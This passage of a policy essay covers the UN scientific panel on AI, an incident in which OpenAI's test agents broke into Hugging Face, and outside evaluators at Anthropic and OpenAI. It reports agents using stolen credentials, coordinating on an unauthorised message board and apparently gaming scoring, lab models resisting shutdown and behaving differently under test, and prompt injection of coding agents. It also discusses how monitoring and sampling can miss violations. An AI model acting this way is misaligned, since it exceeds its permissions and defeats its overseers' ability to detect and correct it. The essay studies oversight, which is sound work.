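Campaigners say the group has let the major powers put off a treaty while they develop the weapons. Much of the record supports this. The review conferences of 2021 and 2026 both led to more talks, and by 2028 the discussions will have lasted fourteen years. Bruun and colleagues also found that the group's three-year mandate made states cautious in other forums. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution scheduled no new meetings, apparently because governments were waiting for the outcome of the Geneva talks.

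States that wanted a treaty could have left the talks at any time, but most stayed. In a September 2026 speech, South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate and warned against moving the talks to another forum. Russia and the United States could delay a treaty that included them but could not stop a hundred other countries from writing their own. Those countries waited because they thought a treaty without the main producers of autonomous weapons would be worth much less.

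Defenders of the group say it has given governments a common language for later law. This is partly true, though the language is older than the report. Many states and the ICRC had for years described these weapons as systems that select and engage targets without further human intervention. In 2026, the United States, Russia and China accepted a description too, along with some wording on human control. They did so after others had removed much of what the three states disliked, and on the understanding that it committed them to nothing.

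The delay looks like the larger effect so far, because no government has given up or restricted a weapon as a result of the talks. The major powers can also deal with one another without the group, as the United States and China did in November 2026 when they reached a separate understanding on human involvement in military decisions. The shared wording could still be useful in 2028. If the group has a finished text by then and a few countries refuse to make it binding, the others could take it to the General Assembly and put it to a vote.

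## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess artificial intelligence every year, but only its civilian uses. The Panel's members are scientists who speak for themselves, unlike the delegates in the autonomous weapons talks, and no government can block what they write. But they have no right to examine any company's AI systems. This limit mattered more in September 2026, when the Panel published an assessment of an incident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

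### From an advisory body to a panel

Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-Level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. In its final report in September 2024, the body proposed a scientific panel modelled on the climate panel, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). Governments took up the idea a few days later in the Global Digital Compact, a political statement. They settled the details nearly a year later, on 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly passed a resolution that created both the Panel and a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

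More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 seats. According to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, the UN's digital technology office and two UN agencies reviewed the candidates. Guterres gave the Assembly a single list of names, which it approved in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate objected that the UN was exceeding its mandate and should not dictate how AI is governed. Despite the US vote, the Panel includes two Americans, along with two Chinese members and one Russian.

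Members serve for three years and promise not to take instructions from any government. They elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

### What the Panel may do

The Assembly asked for an annual report that draws together "existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and for shorter thematic briefs whenever the Panel thinks they are needed. The report should be relevant to policy but should not recommend specific policies. The Panel presents it at the Dialogue but has no negotiating mandate.

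The resolution also limits the Panel to "the non-military domain", so it does not cover autonomous weapons, or chemical and biological misuse involving armed forces. According to SpaceDaily, Guterres told a summit in New Delhi that the Panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", which is an ambitious goal for a group that reviews other people's research.

The Assembly wanted Guterres to support the Panel "within existing resources". At a press conference, a journalist pointed out that the UN expected to run out of money in July, the month of the first Dialogue (United Nations). Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a private funder, contributed money or in-kind help, and the Panel's secretariat says the work would have been impossible without these contributions.

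The members first met online on 3 March 2026. They spent three days together in Madrid in April, held more than 60 online meetings, and published their preliminary report on 1 July. UN staff helped draft and edit the report, but the members directed its content. Governments did not approve it line by line, which they do for the climate panel's summaries. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to agree with every point. Readers can't tell who disagreed with what, whereas at Dogger Bank everyone knew that the Russian commissioner had dissented.

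### What the preliminary report found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI's capabilities were growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The best models scored about 95 per cent on a test of doctoral-level science, up from 36 per cent in 2023. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the best score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026.

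The Panel also cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own to reach a goal, can complete doubles every four to seven months. If agents can now complete one-hour tasks, in two years they would complete 64-hour tasks if the length doubled every four months, but only about 11-hour tasks if it doubled every seven.

Safeguards had not kept up. Attackers could hide instructions in documents that widely used coding agents read, tricking the agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts. Developers that keep a model on their own servers have the most power to prevent misuse, but the Panel judges even their measures insufficient. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. Companies also set their own thresholds for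 when a model is too dangerous to release, with no outside verification.

The Panel reports that the United States had 75 per cent of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025, China had 15 per cent and the rest of the world had 10 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35 and the rest of the world produced 13. Private companies made 91 per cent of these models, so a few firms make most of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

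The most alarming findings concern loss of control. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Some can recognise when they are being tested, and might behave better during the test than afterwards. The Panel says that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions, that evidence of violations is accumulating, and that existing oversight cannot deal adequately with systems that hide their abilities or intentions.

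### How strong the evidence is

The climate panel attaches graded terms such as "high confidence" to its findings, but the AI panel has no such scale. It gives a source for most of its claims, and near the end of its report it lists examples of subjects on which it cannot draw confident conclusions, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, what it will do to jobs, how much it will help terrorists make biological weapons, and whether existing governance measures work.

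Loss of control is not on that list, although the Panel doesn't claim to know how likely it is. The laboratory results show that agents sometimes disobey, which is a much weaker claim than that they would escape control outside the laboratory. The Panel states that reliable methods of keeping control "remain underdeveloped", but the only source it cites for this is a theoretical paper from 2015. The statement is probably still true, but an eleven-year-old paper can't show that. Bengio said at the launch that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The lack of a guarantee is a good reason for caution, but policymakers can't infer from it whether the chance of catastrophe is one in ten or one in a million.

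The Panel is also inconsistent about jobs. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 15 per cent relative to others, while a Danish study found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. In one chapter the Panel treats this contrast as evidence that different institutions produce different outcomes from the same technology, but in its list of gaps it says that current research allows no clear conclusion. The second reading is safer because the two studies measured different things.

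### Relying on what companies disclose

The Panel's mandate gives it no power to demand a company's models or internal records, or to require its staff to answer questions, so any cooperation is voluntary. According to the Panel, developers largely design the tests of their own products, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share, apart from some disclosures required by law. The Panel concludes that without independent assessment of the kind that exists for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

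Selective disclosure can make a dangerous AI model look safe. Suppose such a model has an even chance of passing each of a series of independent safety tests. It would pass five in a row only about 3 per cent of the time, so five passes out of five would be reassuring. But if the developer ran 20 tests, the model would have a more than 99 per cent chance of passing at least five, and the developer could publish only those five. A panel reading the published results cannot tell these cases apart unless it knows how many tests the developer ran.

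The preliminary report's account of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the problem. The Panel reports that advanced models found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security, and another that had survived for 16 years in common video software. The Panel's references for Mythos include two documents by Anthropic itself. For flaws in the Firefox browser, it could cite Mozilla, which makes Firefox and had to fix them. Mozilla's security fixes rose from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Mozilla's count is better evidence because Mozilla could check for itself whether each flaw was real. But outsiders could not learn from either source how the model behaved in tests that Anthropic did not describe.

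Some methods the Panel considers promising require even deeper access. For example, researchers can train a program to estimate from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest, but only if they can see that activity. Companies that keep their models private would have to give trusted evaluators this access.

### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were taking part in an internal cybersecurity evaluation and used stolen or compromised credentials, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. One of the models behind the agents had not yet been released.

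The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on this incident, on 21 September. It released an unedited advance version because world leaders were gathering in New York that week. In the Panel's press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions that could together lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred "in a real system, not a laboratory". The Panel said that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

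The press release offers two explanations of what went wrong. The "default interpretation" is that somebody neglected basic cybersecurity. The Panel worries more about the second, which is that current training methods may give agents goals that nobody intended, and that the agents may then break safety rules on purpose and cover it up. An investigator could check the first explanation against network settings and access logs. Checking the second would require studying how OpenAI trained the models, comparing earlier versions and running the test again under altered conditions. OpenAI holds most of what an investigator would need for either.

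The Panel could not demand any of this, so its conclusions about OpenAI's conduct can be no more reliable than the accounts from OpenAI and others. In its press release, the Panel doesn't specify who overlooked basic security, though both OpenAI and Hugging Face had systems to protect. The UN's chemical weapons investigators didn't name the culprit either, but they had collected their own samples from the bombs.

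The brief still has some value as an assessment. In little more than two months, Bengio and his colleagues compared the incident with published research on agents that deceive or disobey, and explained to governments why it deserved attention. But a reader who wants to know exactly what happened would need to consult people who have seen the logs.

### The International AI Safety Report

Another international group had reviewed this research before the Panel did. Governments at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned a series of reports, also led by Bengio. The latest, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, came out in February.

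| | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Governments at the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Who wrote it | More than 100 experts, led by Bengio | 40 members, with Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs |
| Governments' role | 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each named an adviser | The Assembly approved the members |
| Subject | Abilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI |
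| Control over the text | The experts | The members |

The two groups work in much the same way, and the Panel relies on the Safety Report for several of its main points. It cites the report for the claim that safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and for what both call the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either act early without evidence or wait for it and risk acting too late. The agreement between the two reports on these points is therefore not independent confirmation.

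The best reason for a second report is that more countries have a stake in it. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mainly poorer ones, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Members from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis help write the UN report, and it covers farming, schooling and the thousands of languages that AI handles badly. In Tigrinya, for example, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". It is hard to say whether a government in Addis Ababa will trust the warnings about loss of control more because of this, but it has less reason to dismiss them as a rich country's concern.

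### Criticisms of the Panel

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the Panel made a political choice when it defined AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning the people who build them. He traces how official definitions have gradually dropped human designers since 2019, and fears that policies based on the Panel's definition will overlook them too. He is right about the definition, but his criticism is too strong as a description of the whole report. The Panel's members also say that private firms make most of the important decisions, and in a passage that Salvaggio quotes, they blame harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment.

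Other passages fit badly with the Panel's mandate to avoid prescribing policy. The Panel says companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that governments should turn from moderating content to regulating how persuasive systems are built. It also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks among governments, scientists and AI developers. A UN panel that recommends the UN as a venue gives some support to the American complaint about overreach, even if the idea is good.

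Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, who represented 134 developing countries in the UN's talks on AI, thinks such panels depend on a fragile balance. Governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Guterres tried to protect that freedom by telling members that their work, unlike the earlier advisory body's, was "scientific" and not "policy-oriented" (the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). But research alone can't determine how much risk is acceptable or who should bear it, and a report on AI governance can hardly avoid either question.

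The Panel also worked fast, which led to mistakes in its report. The executive summary says automated laboratories sped up the discovery of materials tenfold, but the chapters say only that they produced ten times as much data. The summary says that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, while a later chapter says roughly 60 per cent were new since 1940, and only in the United States. A chart caption presents the American share of the 500 largest known computing clusters as a share of the whole world's computing capacity. The report gives the rise in Firefox repairs as 1,000 per cent, although its own numbers imply at least 1,300 per cent.

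None of these errors affects the main conclusions. The members had to finish before the July Dialogue, and they called the report preliminary and promised to revise it. A longer process would have caught more errors, but the climate panel's cycle of six or seven years would be too slow for a technology whose test scores double in months.

A further objection is that the Panel leans towards spreading AI more widely. Much of its report concerns poorer countries' lack of computers, data and trained people, which the Panel treats as a gap to close. The Panel says that by using models with published weights, a country can keep sensitive data at home and avoid being cut off by a foreign supplier. It also says that developers can do almost nothing to stop misuse of those models. The Panel acknowledges the conflict but doesn't explain how to choose between wider access and tighter control. In its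 defence, the Assembly asked it to study opportunities as well as risks, and the Panel stresses that access without skills, institutions and local testing often brings little benefit.

A former OECD official complains in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* that when the Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, it heard from technology executives and Bengio but not from Ressa, and neglected the effects on jobs, inequality and women. The Council chose the speakers and subject, and the Panel's own report covers the effects on all three.

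### Has anyone changed a commitment?

The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, five days after the Panel's *Preliminary Report* came out. On its website, the Panel calls the report a "common scientific starting point" for the Dialogue. Delegates could read the executive summary in the UN's six official languages, but the full text only in English and French. Governments had very little time to study the findings and change their positions, so any close match between a government's speech in Geneva and the report probably reflects views it already held.

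The Dialogue was a forum for discussion, and governments did not negotiate a treaty there. No government or company appears to have made or changed a commitment because of the Panel's report, in Geneva or later in 2026.

If the Panel has influenced governments, the most plausible example is a proposal by Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries. According to IPS Journal, they want common safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee the most advanced AI. Independent evaluations would address the Panel's complaint about developers' goodwill. But the Safety Report had made the same complaint in February, and the breach of Hugging Face gave governments a reason to act even without the Panel. No one has yet committed to the proposed measures.

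The September brief reached a more powerful audience. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reported the brief's warning within hours of its release, and Bengio addressed the Security Council later that week. The Council might have invited him without the Panel, since he was already one of the best-known scientists in the field. TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks* reported that in November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres was still urging governments to create a global framework for risk assessment and independent evaluation.

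The Panel's members took their seats only in February 2026, so it is early to judge its influence. The first ozone assessment also had no effect on the treaty that governments were then finishing, though later ozone panels had much more influence. But those later panels advised governments that had already agreed to cut CFCs and had promised to review the limits at fixed dates. The AI panel's next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, but governments have no existing commitment to review. The United States, which has most of the computing power, voted against the Panel's membership, and American companies can decide what information to show the members.

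## Outside evaluators and AI developers' safety claims

The UN's AI panel had to rely on secondhand accounts when it assessed the breach of Hugging Face. By the time its brief came out, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had examined OpenAI's internal records of the incident. METR cannot bind a company and can enter one only by invitation. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI invited it and several other groups to work inside the companies as embedded evaluators.

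The main task of outside evaluators is to test developers' safety claims, which are statements that a model, safeguard or practice keeps some risk below a certain level. For example, a developer might claim that its monitoring would catch an AI agent that disobeyed instructions. The developer knows far more than anyone else about whether such a claim is true, and it usually wants people to believe it.

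### Testing by invitation

Outsiders had been testing AI models before release for several years. OpenAI says it began this practice with the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. For GPT-5, it asked outside teams to look for deception and skill at cyberattacks, among other things. Tests like these show how a model behaves shortly before release but reveal little about how it came to behave that way.

The company could also control what the testers published. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the evaluation.

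METR also reviews companies' written arguments about risk. In May 2026 it examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI systems that automate AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic kept working with METR afterwards, which is some evidence that an evaluator could criticise its host without losing access.

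### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

On 28 July, two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR published an outline of the questions an outside investigation of such an incident should answer and the access it might need. OpenAI then let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records of the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

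METR investigated what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together, and published its findings on 26 August. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged messages on a board OpenAI had not authorised. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. OpenAI had already said in July that the agents were its own, so METR did not have to establish whose they were.

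At least one company commitment came before the report. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The published findings can't have prompted that pause, although METR's investigators may have told OpenAI some of what they had found before publication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to admit more outside evaluators, but by then he had other reasons to do so. The hack had alarmed politicians, a researcher at Anthropic had resigned with dire warnings, and Anthropic had just made the same promise.

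### The promises of September

Anthropic made its promise in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also dated 12 September. He urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He also proposed bringing outside evaluators into the companies. Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would follow Anthropic's example.

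On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the Accord as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. It calls for internal controls, a committee of each company's board and an external auditor. The Accord is a political statement with no legal force, so a company that ignored the auditor clause would face embarrassment at most.

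Amodei presented outside evaluators as part of a plan to slow down, but according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, AI companies were also pitching them as a way to advance safely without slowing down. Companies with either aim could promise to use outside evaluators because an evaluator who finds a problem has no power to stop anything.

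### What each company agreed to

Agreeing on terms took weeks. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks, and on 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to most of the internal systems that its own risk assessors use. Anthropic compared this to the way regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is too favorable to Anthropic's arrangement, because a bank cannot choose its regulator.

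Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier, which adds access close to an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also arranging work with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and has been talking to Hugging Face.

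On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers; Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models; and Transluce, which builds tools for examining them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and partly trained versions of its models. The first assessments cover models that OpenAI is still training or using only internally, where a failure could do harm before any customer sees the model.

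The table compares the terms of three arrangements, as NDTV, Mowshowitz and METR have reported them. The first arrangement began before Amodei's essay and is separate from the embedded team that Anthropic announced in October.

| | METR's review of Anthropic's research pace | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 12 August to 29 October | Announced 15 October | Four months, announced 16 November |
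| People | About two and a half full-time | Six | Six |
| Access | Internal data on models, training and staff | Most internal systems, but not model architecture, customer data or legally privileged material | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Redaction | Anything not already public | A few narrow categories | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
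| Interviews | About 15, on agreed subjects | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Usable in public only if OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently |

METR's assignment at OpenAI is more specific than its work at Anthropic. It will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can examine partly trained versions of the model. It has also preliminarily agreed to test the software that monitors OpenAI's models. Goodfire's researchers will use their own tools to study training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what they learn.

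An evaluator that depends on fees from the companies it evaluates has a reason to please them. METR does not accept compensation for its evaluations, though companies give it access to models and free tokens, the units in which they measure use. It is funded by donations and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR could therefore fund its work without any one company's goodwill, but it would lose the access to models that the work requires.

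### The evaluators' own conditions

Six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included a member of METR's policy staff, several leaders of Transluce and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics. The letter lists five conditions that would make embedded evaluation credible: independence, a range of evaluators, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of the company's own senior risk assessors.

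Anthropic gives METR nearly the access the letter calls for, but not its other evaluators. The letter would let companies withhold data belonging to customers and other third parties, while Anthropic also withholds its model architecture, the basic design of its AI systems. Anthropic says such details have a high risk of leaking. But some designs may make a model's reasoning harder to follow, so an evaluator who can't see the architecture may miss a reason today's monitoring would fail on a future model. OpenAI's agreements fall further short because the company selects the material for each assessment.

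The condition on independence excludes evaluators that a developer owns or that do other significant business with it. METR easily meets this condition, but Goodfire is harder to classify. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal counts in favour of its independence, but a company that a developer might buy has a more complicated interest in the results than a nonprofit does.

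The letter allows redactions to protect intellectual property, so companies can keep the trade secrets they care most about. It requires a time limit on the redaction process, "prompt and unfiltered" communication with company boards, and one-to-one conversations with staff. The conversations matter because records show only what somebody chose to write down. An engineer can tell an evaluator which test people inside the company distrust, or which warning nobody followed up.

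Apollo's agreement weakens this source of evidence. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can't publish the information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it another way. OpenAI's concern is reasonable, since one person's casual remark may be wrong. But the rule gives the company most control over the information that is hardest to confirm elsewhere. Apollo is allowed to tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions, but in a small team, that disclosure could help managers guess who had spoken.

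### The dismissed researchers

Employees had a recent reason to be careful. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their messages with that researcher to disappear. The dismissals followed a week later, in simultaneous meetings.

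OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company denied firing them for raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, though the company did not publicly specify what else they had done.

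The researchers say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that the company told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and added, "talking to METR was my job". The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he says he believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three said they feared their former colleagues would now be afraid to speak.

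Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but many people use that setting for ordinary conversations. OpenAI could have good legal reasons to say little about a personnel matter, but a company with bad reasons would also benefit from saying little. The researchers' more specific prediction was that OpenAI would use the affair as a pretext to pull back from METR. That had not happened by November, when the company signed a new agreement with METR.

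The effect on future inquiries may be the same whoever is right. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't know how to avoid doing the same, so the safest response is to say less to evaluators. Anthropic encouraged employees to talk to METR as they would to a colleague, which addresses this worry better than a general promise not to punish people for speaking out.

### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

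According to Mowshowitz, Altman had promised the same kind of embedded evaluators as Anthropic, with employee-level access. He says the November agreements don't provide that. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and does not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that it may be retreating to an easier promise. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

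OpenAI's best defence is that it calls the agreements a first phase. It has chosen credible evaluators, and nobody forced it to give them source code or partly trained models. Mowshowitz welcomes the work for these reasons and thinks the Accord's weaker terms may well be satisfied. An October pilot is less encouraging. OpenAI said it had embedded researchers from METR and Redwood to assess its safety systems, but METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

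On the terms known so far, the critics are right about access. Apollo's team sees the models and records that OpenAI has selected, whereas an employee with comparable duties could investigate a suspicion in other systems. A later phase could still close this gap. For now, OpenAI has met the weaker commitment but only part of the stronger one.

### Apollo's four claims

The design of Apollo's assessment is more promising than its access. Developers often make a broad claim, for example that a model is safe to use inside the company, which an evaluator can neither confirm nor refute in one step. Apollo will examine four narrower claims about subversion, which here means an AI model covertly working against its developers' intentions:

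1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests, including attempts to provoke it, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model were reasoning about subversion, the developer could detect this.

Each claim needs its own evidence. For the first, evaluators have to examine the tasks and rewards used in training. Apollo Research argues that testing only a model's final version is not enough to find scheming, because the model may have learned to hide it. Earlier versions may still show the behaviour openly, and evaluators can also learn from the records how the developer responded to any warning signs.

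The claims also depend on one another. If the fourth is false, detecting no attempts is weak evidence for the third. The second is weaker if models can tell when they are being tested, as the UN panel says some can. Separating the claims lets Apollo say which ones the evidence supports and which it could not assess. Separating them could also help governments under a treaty, since one state might have to check another's safety case, the structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

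The third claim shows how much a clean record can prove. Suppose evaluators pick 3,000 of a company's agent runs at random, check each one carefully and find no violations. Let *p* be the true share of runs with a violation. If the runs are independent, the chance of finding none is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰.

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, this chance is just under 5 per cent. So the evaluators can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but they can't rule out any lower rate. If the company's agents carry out a million runs a day, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 1,000 violations every day. To show at most about one violation a day, the evaluators would need roughly three million clean runs.

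Real evidence will often be weaker than this. If the reviewers notice only half of all violations, the same clean sample is compatible with a violation rate of up to 2 in 1,000. Agents that communicate also aren't independent, as Hugging Face showed. If the 3,000 runs come from 30 groups of 100 agents, and each group misbehaves together or not at all, the evaluators have only 30 independent observations. Zero violations would then be compatible with nearly one group in ten misbehaving.

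A company can avoid the sampling problem by having software check every run, but the result then depends on the software's accuracy. If it wrongly flags one innocent run in a thousand, a million daily runs would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and staff would have to find any real violations among them. METR's planned test of OpenAI's monitoring therefore bears directly on Apollo's third claim, although OpenAI has assigned the two to different evaluators.

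### Had AI doubled Anthropic's pace of research?

METR's longest published inquiry shows how an embedded assessment can test a claim in practice. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of two, as Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In September, the company put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical document that accompanies a new model, according to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

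The size of the speedup matters for safety because faster improvement in capabilities brings new risks sooner and leaves less time to prepare. Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thought the company had probably crossed it by November.

A claim about the pace of research may refer to how fast employees work, how fast the company's models improve, or how much of that improvement AI has caused. These can differ widely. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that the models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both numbers could be right, because if AI did 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would take about half as long. But METR considered the polls very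 weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains do not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

For its main estimate, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 in its document on Claude Haiku 5.5, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR also counted new models that the company had not released. Nobody outside the company could have seen this part of the acceleration. Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up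 its own development?*.

The estimate depends on how the calculation is done. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave only 1.4. To explain the lower number, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The index also covers mostly tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work.

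METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. METR estimated that AI had produced most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but it called this judgment very uncertain and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

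These numbers don't clearly contradict Anthropic's August claim. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. With METR's low and high estimates, that figure would be about 1.2 or 2.6 times. Most of the measured acceleration took place within a single year, so it is too early to be sure it will last.

METR criticized the August report more strongly in a separate document. Anthropic had given METR a private version with a central estimate that AI had sped up research by a factor of just under two. According to Brinsa, the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement that AI had not sped up research by a factor of two was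 therefore literally true on that measure, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the figure was to two. METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

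### What the redactions hide

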